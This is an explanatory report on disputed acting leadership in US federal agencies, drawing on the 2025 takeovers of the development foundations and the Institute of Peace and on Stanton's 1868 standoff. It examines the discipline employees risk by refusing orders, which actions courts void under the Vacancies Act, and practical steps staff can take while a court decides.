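In February 2025 the president ordered the United States African Development Foundation, the Inter-American Foundation and the United States Institute of Peace to cut back to the minimum the law requires. Boards run all three, so the Vacancies Act did not let the president appoint a temporary head. The administration fired board members and then had whoever remained, or a newly named "acting" member, replace the chief executive.

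The African foundation's staff refused first. Ward Brehm, its president, wrote that Pete Marocco, the administration's choice, would hold no position there until the Senate had confirmed him. On 5 March employees kept Marocco and members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the offices. Marocco and the team returned the next day with US marshals and went in. Brehm sued, and Judge Richard Leon briefly protected his job but on 11 March refused a longer order. Marocco then dismantled most of the foundation. The same court did not grant relief to the foundation's grant recipients until a year later.

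Marocco also took over the Inter-American Foundation, making himself chief executive in a decision in which no other board member took part. The recorded resistance there came mainly from Sara Aviel, the woman he replaced, who sued. In April 2025 a trial judge ordered the government to recognise Aviel as still in office, finding that the loss of her post, together with the threat to the foundation's survival, was irreparable harm.

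On 5 June the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order in *Aviel v. Gor*. Judge Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, reasoned that the law lets the foundation's board appoint its chief executive, so the president probably could not remove her. He added that the president probably could not appoint Marocco to the board either. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, and the government later used her reasoning in its fallback argument against Perlmutter. Pan called *Aviel* the closest precedent to Perlmutter's case.

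The Institute of Peace, a research and mediation body that Congress founded as a nonprofit corporation, held out longest of the three. On 14 March the administration dismissed most of its board. The remaining members, who included the secretaries of state and defence, replaced acting president George Moose with Kenneth Jackson. Institute staff and their outside lawyer turned the new team away twice that day, the second time when it arrived with FBI agents. The institute controlled its own headquarters and hired its own guards.

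On Monday, 17 March, the new team got inside, and Washington's city police removed Moose and his colleagues. The police said that federal prosecutors had shown them a document naming Jackson as acting president. In effect, officers with no background in the law of appointments had to choose between two claimants based on that document. Two months later Judge Beryl Howell ruled the takeover unlawful, and Moose's team returned to the building. On 27 June the D.C. Circuit suspended her ruling, and the administration took control again. In December 2025 it put Trump's name on the institute.

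### The War Department in 1868

The most famous American dispute of this kind began in 1867. President Andrew Johnson wanted to remove his secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, who sided with Congress over how to govern the defeated South. Congress had passed the Tenure of Office Act earlier that year, requiring the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss many senior officials. Johnson suspended Stanton in August. The Senate refused to approve the suspension, and Stanton returned to office in January 1868.

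On 21 February Johnson dismissed Stanton anyway and named Lorenzo Thomas, the army's adjutant general, acting secretary. Stanton refused to leave. The Senate resolved the same day that Johnson had no power to remove him, and the next morning Stanton had Thomas arrested for violating the 1867 law. Thomas got bail, returned to the department and demanded the office, but left without it. For the next three months he attended cabinet meetings as secretary, while Stanton kept control of the department and slept there for much of that time.

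The House impeached Johnson on 24 February, largely over Stanton's dismissal. In May the Senate fell one vote short of convicting him, and Stanton resigned on 26 May. Congress passed the first general Vacancies Act two months later.

Stanton had kept the office with the help of the Tenure of Office Act, which Congress repealed in 1887. In 1926 the Supreme Court said that the act had been invalid. Anyone who obeyed Stanton in March 1868 was therefore following a man who was supported by a statute and the Senate but who, by the Court's later reasoning, had already lost his job.

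### What went with refusal

| Dispute | Who advised the resisters | Who controlled the building | Support from another branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress, 2025 | The Library's general counsel | The Library and the Capitol Police | Republican leaders in Congress hesitated; an appeals court protected Perlmutter | Newlen still in charge in 2026 |
| African Development Foundation, 2025 | Its president rejected Marocco's title in writing | Staff for a day, then Marocco with US marshals | A court ruled against Marocco, but late | Marocco took over |
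| Inter-American Foundation, 2025 | Little on record; Aviel had her own lawyers | Marocco, until the court order | Trial and appeals courts | Aviel reinstated |
| Institute of Peace, 2025 | An outside lawyer | The institute for three days, then the administration with city police | A trial court, until the appeals court intervened | The administration took over |
| War Department, 1868 | Stanton relied on the 1867 law and the Senate's resolution | Stanton | Both houses of Congress | Stanton stayed three months |

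Less is known about who controlled the computer systems and bank accounts. Newlen could still email the whole Library on the morning of the confrontation, and Marocco was able to cancel grants at both foundations, so in these cases whoever controlled the offices seems to have controlled the systems too.

The strength of the legal case did not distinguish the refusals that lasted from those that failed. In all four disputes of 2025, a court found at some stage that the newcomer's claim was unlawful or probably unlawful. The resisters at the African foundation and the Institute of Peace lost their buildings before any such ruling, and the rulings did not give them lasting control.

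Who guarded the building seems to have mattered more. The Capitol Police answer to Congress, so the Justice Department could not simply direct them to let Blanche's aides in. The African foundation had nobody who could stop federal marshals, and the institute's private guards could not keep out the city police. Aviel, the exception, lost control of her foundation but got it back because a judge acted within about six weeks, before it had ceased to exist.

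Having an in-house lawyer take a position may also have mattered a good deal. At the Library, the general counsel came to the door and told the visitors to leave. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also followed the advice of their own agency's lawyer, though she sided with the president.

Newlen had another advantage, since he could point to a rule that made him acting Librarian. This gave employees a leader to follow if they did not follow the White House's order. Brehm, Moose and Stanton each had to argue that their dismissal had not taken effect, which is harder for employees to check than a line of succession.

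The effect of support in Congress is harder to judge because of its timing. The staff turned Nieves and Perkins away at about nine on Monday morning, and Republican leaders voiced their doubts only later that day and on Wednesday. Their support could have prompted the refusal only if the staff expected it, but it may help explain why the refusal lasted. The leaders may also have found it easier to hesitate because the staff had already refused.

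These features are hard to separate, since the Library has its own general counsel, a police force that answers to Congress and attentive party leaders largely because it works for Congress. The sample is also skewed toward resistance. Reporters and courts notice when staff lock a newcomer out, but agencies whose staff let the newcomer in leave little record, and some of those agencies may also have had good lawyers and friends in Congress. All five disputes were chosen because somebody resisted, so they can suggest what to look for in the next one but cannot show what caused the resistance.

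## What happens to staff who guess wrong, and to the orders they carried out

Federal employees who refuse an order can lose pay or their job, even if they had good reason to refuse. Those who obey a boss without a lawful title rarely suffer for it, and the larger risk is that a court will cancel their work. Employees who refuse usually fare worse than those at the Library of Congress, where Robert Newlen was still in charge more than a year after staff turned the president's appointees away.

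### Obey first, complain later

Managers can charge a disobedient employee with either insubordination or failure to follow instructions. Only insubordination requires proof that the employee meant to refuse, according to FELTG's *Willful and Intentional*, written for people who discipline federal staff. An employee who sets aside emails from both claimants until a court rules may therefore be charged with failure to follow instructions, even without explicitly refusing an order.

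The general rule is "obey now, grieve later", meaning that the employee carries out the order, then files a formal complaint (a grievance). Sincere doubt is not enough to justify refusing. *AFGE Local 1857 and Sacramento Air Logistics Center, McClellan AFB* (1990), a Federal Labor Relations Authority decision, concerned an employee contesting a one-day suspension. The arbitrator had ruled against him, holding that employees must comply even if they "sincerely believe" that an order breaks the regulations.

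The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from disciplined federal employees, once softened this rule and then restored it. A Defense Department employee named Pedeleose had refused to cooperate with an investigation he thought was illegal. The Board at first excused him, partly because his refusal had done little harm. The government's personnel office asked it to reconsider, and in 2009 the Board held that an agency need not show harm, according to *Obey now, grieve later rule*, a law firm's account.

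Pedeleose then appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, the court called his view an "unsupported subjective belief" and noted that nobody had ever found the investigation unlawful. It cited a 1984 case in which it had upheld discipline because the order "was not unlawful on its face". The court left his thirty-day suspension in place.

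### Orders that an employee may refuse

Congress has made an exception for some illegal orders. Under section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency may not punish an employee for refusing an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation".

Congress added "rule, or regulation" to the provision in 2017 in response to a court ruling, as Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now, grieve later* (2019) explains. In the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), an employee said his agency had retaliated because he refused to break the government's purchasing regulations. The provision then mentioned only "a law", and the court held that this meant a statute. The committee report on the House's *Follow the Rules Act* describes the change as a clarification, but the Board has refused to apply it to earlier refusals, according to a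 case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

This protection is of limited use in a leadership dispute because it depends on what the order requires the employee to do, not on who gives it. When Mick Mulvaney froze hiring at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, a personnel officer who left a post unfilled broke no obvious law, whether or not Mulvaney was lawfully acting director. The Vacancies Act limits who may perform the duties of a vacant office and cancels some of what an unauthorized person does, but it does not forbid subordinates to follow that person's instructions. To use the protection, an employee would have to point to some other law that the order required them to break.

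The wording also seems not to protect an employee who refuses an order because of a reasonable but mistaken reading of a regulation, since that order was not one that "would require" a violation.

### Does an invalid appointment excuse disobedience?

No court or board seems to have decided whether an employee may disobey a supervisor because the supervisor's appointment was invalid. The employee's best argument comes from the definition of insubordination. In *Phillips v. General Services Administration* (1989), the Federal Circuit described it as refusing an authorised order that the superior is "entitled to have obeyed". Someone who does not lawfully hold an office is arguably not entitled to have their orders obeyed.

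The closest cases went against the employee. A civilian named Nikolaou refused a military supervisor's orders because he thought civilians did not have to follow them. The Federal Circuit (1988) held that he had to obey any supervisor, including military ones, and should have complained afterwards, as he had been advised. FedSmith's *Work Now, Grieve Later...Or Pay Consequences* (2008) describes a Postal Service equipment manager, Parbs, whom a supervisor from another unit told to put a machine back into service. He replied that she was not his direct supervisor and should "talk to the hand", and he also lost. In both cases, though, the supervisor lawfully held the job, and the dispute was only about whether that job carried authority over the employee.

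Most employees get their orders from a division chief or team leader rather than directly from the head of their agency. Nobody questions that manager's own appointment, so refusing the order is ordinary disobedience. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, all six division heads had accepted Mulvaney before the working week began, so almost anyone who refused to follow him would also have been disobeying their own manager.

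A refusal is probably easiest to defend after a court has ruled against the claimant and the ruling plainly covers the order. Before that, an employee would have to persuade the Board that the claimant's title was invalid and that this excused the refusal. The second point would be new law.

Refusing can also be risky for someone whose own title is sound. Victor Morales was acting chief executive of the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees the broadcaster Voice of America, and had delegated nearly all his powers to his senior adviser, Kari Lake. In June 2025 he refused to sign layoff notices for 639 employees, so Lake signed them herself. By the end of July she had replaced him as acting chief executive. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not explain why he lost the post, but it found no apparent defect in his appointment and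 held that Lake had never lawfully been acting chief executive.

### Stop-work orders at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025

Staff can also get into trouble by obeying orders, even when only one person claims to be in charge. Russell Vought became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025. On Saturday, 8 February, he told employees to stop examining companies, writing rules and pursuing investigations, unless he approved the work or the law required it. On Monday he sent a broader order: "Please do not perform any work tasks."

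Mark Paoletta, whom Vought described as the bureau's chief legal officer, told enforcement staff the same day that failing to follow the instructions "constitutes insubordination". Banking Dive reported that the bureau had not publicly announced that Paoletta worked there. He was the top lawyer at the White House budget office, which Vought also ran, and he had a bureau email address.

Employees asked their managers and one another whether reading email or finishing compulsory online training counted as work. Two senior officials avoided the problem by deciding to resign. One of them, supervision director Lorelei Salas, wrote that she did not think it "appropriate, nor lawful" to stop all examinations. The bureau set up a tip line where companies could report staff who were still pursuing them.

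Three weeks later, the chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, complained that staff had stopped too much work. On 2 March he wrote that some employees "have not been performing statutorily required work" and that they did not need approval for that work, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Wanted Employees to Work Despite Vought's Order, Tip Line* (2025). The next day a judge was due to hear claims that the administration was illegally shutting the bureau down, which may explain the timing.

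Cassandra Huggins, a senior manager in the supervision division, told her staff on 3 March not to work without authorisation. Paoletta wrote to her the next day with "significant concerns". Huggins replied that she had only wanted to make sure nobody disobeyed Vought's 8 February order to stop all supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Internal CFPB Emails Show Struggle to Get Employees Back to Work* (2025) notes that Paoletta again told her to do legally required work but did not say whether the examinations required by the Dodd-Frank Act should resume.

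Huggins at least had a written order to point to. The exception for work "required by law" left each employee to decide what the law required. Employees faced a threat of discipline for doing too much and a reprimand for doing too little. The judge later found that the bureau's leaders had tried to close it. A panel of the appeals court lifted her order, but the court has since sided with the employees' union and blocked job cuts, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

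### Whether a fired employee can get the job back

A wrongly fired employee would normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate them with back pay. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 lets agencies remove protected employees only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", so the agency has to give a reason and defend it.

The current administration has fired some employees citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. If courts accept this as sufficient grounds, the government could dismiss someone who backed the wrong claimant without charging them with insubordination. The question of whether the claimant lawfully held the office might then never come up.

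One of those fired was Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years. The government argued that she had to take her case to the Board, but Furman (2026) disagreed in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. The judge reasoned that the Board's jurisdiction covers removals for cause under the 1978 law (SDNY Blog, *Judge Furman*), and the government had not claimed to be using that law. Its "sole reliance on the Constitution" therefore let her sue in an ordinary federal court (CBS News, *Judge allows Maurene Comey's lawsuit challenging her firing to move forward*). In October 2026 Furman ruled that such firings violate both the civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

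The case of Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is closer to that of staff in a leadership dispute, because the government accused her of going around her superiors. The Department of Homeland Security announced that it had fired her for "circumventing leadership" to pay for migrants' hotel rooms in New York, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. Judge Michael Nachmanoff also rejected the constitutional argument. He relied on nearly 140 years of Supreme Court decisions that let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers, Lawfare reported. His ruling did not immediately settle whether she would return to work.

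The Board, by contrast, accepted in a decision reported in March 2026 that the administration could fire immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, without cause. The ruling could affect in-house judges across the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026).

In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear the immigration judges' appeal, although three judges usually hear an appeal (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The immigration judges' *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) argues that Congress may regulate the removal of inferior officers and that a government victory "would unleash chaos". A ruling for the government could make it harder for other employees with similar jobs to get relief from the Board, though it would not bind Furman or Nachmanoff.

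Employees harmed by someone who does not lawfully hold office may be able to go straight to court. In the Lake case, the government argued that employees facing layoffs had to use the civil service system first, but the judge ruled that they could skip it when challenging the authority of the official carrying out the layoffs. The ruling does not establish that employees could have ignored that official's orders beforehand.

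### What section 3348 cancels

An employee who obeys an invalid claimant usually keeps their job, but what they did on the claimant's orders may be invalid. Section 3348 of the Vacancies Act provides that if nobody is lawfully serving in an office, only the head of the agency may perform that office's functions. If the vacant office is the agency head's own, nobody may. Anything that anyone else does in performing those functions has "no force or effect", and nobody may ratify it (make it valid by approving it afterwards).

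Lawyers call such an action void because it never had any legal effect. Many other flawed government actions are only voidable, meaning they stand unless someone challenges them successfully. The agency can defend a voidable action by showing that the mistake did no harm or that a properly appointed official later approved the action.

Congress banned ratification in response to a 1998 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit let a later official approve an acting officer's decision. Because of that approval, the court did not have to decide whether the acting officer had held the post lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee worried that the Vacancies Act would often be impossible to enforce if agencies could ratify decisions this way.

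Section 3348 applies only to an exclusive function, a duty that a statute or regulation requires the particular officer "(and only that officer)" to perform. Regulations count if they were in force at any time in the 180 days before the vacancy, so an agency cannot rewrite them afterwards to make the office's duties disappear. What remains disputed is when a duty belongs to "only" one officer:

- On the narrow reading, a duty is exclusive only if the officer could not have delegated it. Three federal appeals courts, the executive branch and Congress's auditors have taken this view.
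- On the broad reading, a duty is exclusive if a statute or regulation assigns it to one officer and names nobody else, even if that officer could have delegated it. Several trial judges in Washington and California have taken this view.

Under the narrow reading, section 3348 covers few actions, because most agency heads can delegate their duties under general statutes. In *Arthrex*, the Federal Circuit accepted that this reading made the Act's reach "vanishingly small" but thought the text required it. Two years earlier, a trial judge in Washington had rejected the narrow reading, reasoning that Congress passed the Act largely to stop agencies from relying on those same general statutes. The judge's view fits the history better, but the narrow reading is still the safer prediction for most employees, because most appeals courts that have decided the question have chosen it.

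Matthew Whitaker's ban on bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, shows the effect. Whitaker issued it as acting Attorney General, and opponents argued that he did not lawfully hold the post. Two appeals courts let the rule survive that challenge because issuing it was a delegable duty and William Barr, the Senate-confirmed Attorney General who followed, had ratified it. (The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2024 for unrelated reasons.)

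Some duties are exclusive on either reading. For example, one statute bars the director of the government's cybersecurity agency from delegating a particular subpoena power. Other exclusive duties are harder to identify. At the Interior Department, a deputy approved taking land into trust for the Santa Ynez Band of Chumash Indians after the deputy's 210 days as acting assistant secretary had run out. The regulation let deputies decide appeals like this one, but only a decision signed by the assistant secretary was final. In 2019 a trial judge concluded that the power to make a final decision was exclusive, though the regulation never expressly forbade delegating it.

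Section 3348 also exempts some offices, including Senate-confirmed inspectors general and chief financial officers and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board. The Supreme Court's 2017 ruling against Lafe Solomon, who held the labor board post, therefore did not void his decisions. By contrast, two trial judges have applied the section to "acting" board members of the Inter-American Foundation and the African Development Foundation. A different section appears to exempt those boards, but the judges relied on wording in section 3348 that expressly covers them.

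The narrow reading does not conflict with the appeals courts' rulings on US attorneys, which rejected the delegations mainly under section 3347. A person can therefore be running an office unlawfully while many of their actions remain valid or can at least be repaired. In March 2026 a trial judge in New Jersey described this as a "two-tiered system", in which actions that fall under the office's exclusive duties are void and other actions are voidable.

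### The de facto officer doctrine

Under the older de facto officer doctrine, courts may treat the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office as valid, even if it later turns out that the person did not hold it. Members of the public who got a licence or a payment had no practical way to check the official's appointment, and the government could hardly function if every defective appointment reopened years of decisions.

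The doctrine is weakest against someone who objects promptly. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had challenged the appointments of two judges while they were still reviewing his conviction. The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine against him, partly because people would otherwise have little reason to raise such challenges. The D.C. Circuit also refused to use it to save the complaint Solomon's office had brought against the ambulance company SW General.

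The de facto officer doctrine does not seem able to save an exclusive function that section 3348 makes void, because the Ninth Circuit has listed it, alongside harmless error and ratification, as a defence for voidable actions. Routine work that staff do for an invalid head will probably survive, especially if nobody objects at the time. The decisions most at risk are those the law reserves for the head alone and those that injure someone able to sue.

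### Wolf, Cuccinelli and Pendley

The best comparison is the Department of Homeland Security, where courts disagreed about how to treat the consequences of a single chain of defective appointments. After Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen resigned in 2019, Kevin McAleenan became acting secretary under a succession list meant for disasters, not resignations. McAleenan then changed the list, and Chad Wolf took over under the new version. Judges concluded that McAleenan had not been next in line and so had no power to change the list.

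As a result, a New York judge set aside Wolf's 2020 restrictions on a programme that shields from deportation people brought to the United States as children. The department had tried to fix the problem by issuing a new succession order and ratifying Wolf's earlier decisions. The judge thought section 3348 did not forbid the ratification, because Wolf had claimed office under the Homeland Security Act and not the Vacancies Act, but found it ineffective for other reasons.

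Two later trial judges, one in California and one in Washington, held that section 3348 did apply and that even a Senate-confirmed secretary could not ratify rules issued during this period. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit allowed a ratification in a case about immigration bonds because the duty involved could be delegated, so the California judge's reasoning is no longer safe to rely on, even in California.

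Ken Cuccinelli's case had a clearer result. The administration created a new deputy post for him at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, called it first assistant, and treated him as the agency's acting director. In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), a trial judge in Washington ruled that he did not lawfully hold the position. The judge adopted the broad reading of section 3348 and set aside directives that had cut the time asylum seekers were given to prepare for their first interviews. Officers who followed the directives had done nothing wrong, but the judge also set aside their decisions against the people who sued.

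William Perry Pendley never formally held the title of acting director of the Bureau of Land Management, which controls about a tenth of the country's land. The Interior Department instead delegated the director's powers to him and others through 32 temporary orders over three years. In 2020 a trial judge in Montana compared the arrangement to "a matryoshka doll of delegated authorities" and noted that the government had repeatedly presented Pendley as acting director. The judge barred him from using the director's powers and later set aside three land-use plans for Montana that the bureau's staff had spent years preparing.

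The outcome in eastern Virginia also depended on whose authority lay behind the work. A trial judge held that all of Lindsey Halligan's acts as US attorney were void, which ended the prosecutions of James Comey and Letitia James unless the government could win on appeal or start again. The Nevada indictments survived because they rested on the Attorney General's authority, whereas the New York subpoenas rested only on John Sarcone's claim to the acting title.

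None of these rulings penalised the employees who had carried out the orders. Their position would be different if an order would have been illegal no matter who gave it.

### What Congress's auditors report, and what they leave out

Nobody has to sue for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find that an acting officer has stayed too long. On 1 October 2026, its letter B-338094, *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, reported a violation at the Education Department's Institute of Education Sciences. GAO reported another violation that day involving the Commerce Department's inspector general, and it had reported one involving the Education Department's inspector general two weeks earlier.

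GAO sends these letters to the president and Congress, and it decides other questions about the Act when Congress asks, according to its *Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. A letter does not remove anyone or cancel any decision, but it may embarrass an agency into acting, as seems to have happened with Nancy Berryhill at Social Security in 2018. The letters about inspectors general have even less legal force, since section 3348 would not make those officials' actions void.

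GAO's regular letters also don't address whether an acting official was eligible to serve, which is the question that matters most when two people claim the same office. PEER, a group that represents environmental employees, obtained emails during President Trump's first term in which GAO staff explained that they reported time violations, not "the acting official's qualifications". The Yale Journal on Regulation post *Void Where Not Prohibited* calls GAO's findings sporadic and notes that some arrive after the official has left. For instance, GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2025) reported in January 2025 a violation that had begun about a year before, when the Justice Department kept using an acting title for one official after her time ran out.

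A finding of no violation can also mislead staff. In 2025 Cameron Hamilton and then David Richardson ran FEMA as the "senior official performing the duties of" its administrator. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found no violation because neither man's appointment gave him the acting title and the department's order withheld the administrator's exclusive duties. It did not decide whether Richardson had been properly chosen under that order. The Second Circuit, by contrast, looks at what a person does rather than the person's title. An employee who relied on GAO's finding would know that FEMA had avoided the wrong title, but not whether a court would accept the arrangement.

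### The usual cost of each choice

The table assumes that the order itself is lawful apart from any doubt about the claimant's title.

| | The claimant lawfully held the office | The claimant did not lawfully hold the office |
|---|---|---|
| **The employee obeyed** | Usually none. | Usually none for the employee. A court may cancel decisions that only the office-holder could make, and the agency may have to redo the work. |
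| **The employee refused** | Suspension or dismissal. Sincere doubt about the claimant's title is unlikely to help. | Possibly the same punishment at first. The employee may win the job back much later, but no known ruling establishes that the invalid title excuses the refusal. |

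## What staff can do until a court rules

An employee caught between two rival acting leaders usually does best to keep working, get legal advice in writing and postpone any action that a later ruling could not reverse. This avoids refusing an order outright, which agencies punish. However, no court has endorsed this course as a defence, and each step has drawbacks.

### How long the wait can be

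| Dispute | Starting point | First ruling | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Richard Cordray's last day as director, 24 November 2017 | 4 days: judge refuses an emergency order | 47 days: judge refuses a preliminary injunction |
| Copyright Office | The email dismissing Shira Perlmutter, 10 May 2025 | 18 days: judge refuses an emergency order | 81 days: judge refuses a preliminary injunction. 123 days: appeals court protects Perlmutter. 416 days: Supreme Court leaves that order in place |
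| US attorney, northern New York | End of John Sarcone's interim term, 14 July 2025 | 178 days: trial judge rules against Sarcone | 403 days: appeals court agrees |

The two quick rulings were both refusals to intervene, and neither settled who held the office.

The New York courts did decide that question, but they took much longer. According to the Second Circuit, the state attorney general's office went to court two weeks after receiving Sarcone's subpoenas, and the trial judge ruled 142 days after that. By the appeal ruling, the wait was almost twice the usual 210-day limit on acting service. Staff who stopped all disputed work until the courts finished could easily wait longer than either claimant could lawfully serve.

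### 1. Record who claims what, and on which document

Before acting on a disputed order, an employee should note the title each claimant uses, the document supporting that title, who signed the document and when it arrived. It also helps to note whether anyone has confirmed the document. Nobody had confirmed the papers that Todd Blanche's aides brought to the Copyright Office.

Whether a court upholds a document can depend on the title that appears on it. Sarcone's subpoenas named no other prosecutor, so there was little other basis for upholding them when the courts rejected his acting title.

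The drawback of keeping a record is that other people may read it. Outsiders can request it, as one did in 2017 over the bureau's "resistance", and a manager may see a file on two rival bosses as a sign of disloyalty. The safest record stays on the agency's own systems and contains only facts that others can check, without the employee's opinion of either claimant.

### 2. Ask the general counsel for written advice

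Employees should send the request through their manager and ask whose instructions govern a particular task today. A general counsel may not want to tell every employee who the lawful head is while a lawsuit is pending, but can usually answer a question about one task. McLeod's 2017 memo is a good model for the answer because she gave a clear instruction and acknowledged which point was debatable.

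Written advice is evidence of good faith, and it protects some employees. Certifying officers, who confirm that a bill is correct and lawful before the government pays it, must personally repay illegal payments. According to *Relief from Liability*, a U.S. Treasury training guide, the Justice Department has said it will not sue a certifying officer who obtained and followed an opinion from the agency's general counsel, but this assurance covers only payments.

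Asking the general counsel whose orders to follow makes it harder to refuse an order afterwards. Sincere doubt is already a weak defence to a charge of disobedience, and becomes weaker once a lawyer has answered the question. The general counsel represents the agency, so an employee who expects to be disciplined needs a separate lawyer or a union representative.

Legal advice is less reliable if the lawyer who gives it also works for one of the claimants elsewhere, as Mark Paoletta did for Russell Vought in 2025. If the general counsel gives no answer, the employee's manager is usually the safest person to follow, because nobody disputes that manager's appointment.

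### 3. Sort the work

Most tasks in a leadership dispute fall into one of three groups:

- **Shared work** is what both claimants would want done, such as paying staff or answering the public.
- **One-sided work** is what only one claimant wants but the other could later undo, such as pausing a draft rule.
- **Irreversible work** is what only one claimant wants and the other could not undo, such as destroying files.

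A separate check is whether the task is an exclusive function of the agency's head, because the wrong claimant's decision may then be void.

It is better for a manager to sort the whole team's tasks than for each employee to sort their own, because employees who dislike a claimant will be tempted to call every unwelcome order irreversible. The team also has to sort its tasks again after each new order. When Mick Mulvaney froze new rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, for example, work on them no longer had both claimants' support.

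### 4. Carry on with shared work and ask to delay what cannot be undone

Work that either claimant would want done should continue, and much of it will probably stand up legally. In 2020, Congress's auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security's acting leaders had taken office improperly. Inside Government Contracts' *If the Acting DHS Secretary Was Unlawfully Selected* (2020) suggested that "many run-of-the-mill procurement functions presumably would be valid", but warned that lawyers were fiercely debating the question.

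A team can reduce the risk further by acting under the authority of someone whose title nobody disputes, as the Nevada prosecutors did when they relied on the Attorney General's authority.

For one-sided work, employees should generally follow the claimant their managers and the general counsel recognise, and put any objection in writing. They may work for the wrong person for months, but whoever wins in court can reverse the work, and an employee who refuses to do it may be suspended or fired.

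If the work can't be undone, the employee should ask for a short postponement and record the reason, the new date and who agreed to it. Destroying files a week late does much less harm than destroying files that should have been kept, which may be impossible to recover.

Delay is also risky, because a manager may treat it as a failure to follow instructions, and one of the claimants may want staff to wait.

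Delay is sometimes illegal. Congress sets deadlines for some tasks, and the Impoundment Control Act prohibits agencies from withholding or delaying money that Congress has provided unless the president sends Congress a special message (GAO, 2024). If a manager refuses to postpone a task, the employee will usually have to do it, unless doing so would break a law.

### 5. Comply at once with a court order

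A court order overrides the advice of any government lawyer, and it can bind people it does not name. The D.C. Circuit's order protecting Perlmutter also covers the "subordinates and agents" of the officials it names, so anyone who works for one of those officials would risk violating it by helping to remove her.

Staff may struggle to work out what a court order requires. The order protecting Perlmutter does not bind the president, because courts generally may not direct how a president performs official duties. Orders can also be narrow, like Schofield's on Sarcone, or short-lived, like the one that gave the Institute of Peace back to its staff for a few weeks. Before switching from one claimant to the other, staff should ask the general counsel which tasks the order covers and whether it is currently in force.

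### Payment officers can ask before they pay

Under section 3529 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, certifying officers, the disbursing officers who make payments, and agency heads may ask the Comptroller General to rule on a payment before it is made, and the Comptroller General "shall issue" a decision. Congress moved some related work to other agencies in the 1990s, but GAO's *Functions Transferred to the Executive Branch* confirms that the Comptroller General kept the power to advise payment officers.

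A certifying officer's right to ask the Comptroller General for a decision matters because the officer is personally responsible for "the legality of a proposed payment" (OpenJurist, *31 USC 3528*). The right is less useful in a leadership dispute because the question must concern a payment. The Comptroller General might not need to decide who lawfully runs the agency unless the payment depended on the disputed leader's approval.

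The process is also slow. The officer must send a signed letter, and GAO then typically gives the agency two to four weeks to respond. GAO may decline a question that is already before a court, which is hard to reconcile with the words "shall issue". This could keep GAO from deciding many leadership disputes, because they can reach court quickly. Leandra English, for example, sued within two days of the vacancy.

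More seriously, the Justice Department does not accept that the Comptroller General's decisions protect certifying officers. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1991 that the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, could not constitutionally excuse these officers from liability, and that an advance decision would not shield them either. The U.S. Treasury therefore tells certifying officers to take legal questions to their own general counsel. GAO maintains that its decisions are "conclusive on the Executive Branch", but accepts that enforcing them is up to the agencies.

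A certifying officer should get the general counsel's written opinion first, because that is the one the Justice Department has promised to respect. A second opinion from the Comptroller General is still worth requesting, particularly if one of the claimants appointed the general counsel.

Other employees can email GAO's lawyers with questions about the Vacancies Act. The lawyers usually reply quickly, but they give only their personal views, which do not bind GAO.

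### Which referee to rely on

| Referee | Speed | Neutrality | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General counsel | Hours or days | Works for the agency, and a claimant may try to replace them | Agency staff normally follow the advice, but courts need not |
| Office of Legal Counsel | Can advise before the vacancy begins, but does not list individual employees among those it advises | Works for the president, who has often chosen one of the claimants | The executive branch treats its opinions as binding, but courts need not |
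| Comptroller General | Weeks at best, sometimes more than a year | Works for Congress, but the president nominates the holder | Disputed for payments; letters about acting officers remove nobody |
| Congress | Statements within days, a new law in months or years | Party leaders often side with or against the president | Only a law binds staff |
| Union | Days | Represents employees | None, but it can file a grievance or sue |
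| Court | Days for an emergency ruling, months or years for a decision on title | The most independent | Binds the people the order covers |

The Comptroller General's independence from the president may soon be harder to rely on. GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General* lists Orice Williams Brown as acting head since 30 December 2025. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for the 15-year term. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the budget office has disputed GAO's findings and dismissed its authority. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since advanced the nomination, but that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, kept it out of a vote on a group of nominees.

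GAO's findings can also come very late. In early 2023, after staff had worked under Charlotte Dye for more than a year, GAO reported that she had been serving unlawfully as acting general counsel of the Federal Labor Relations Authority since November 2021, according to FedSmith's *Complex Background for FLRA General Counsel Operations* (2023).

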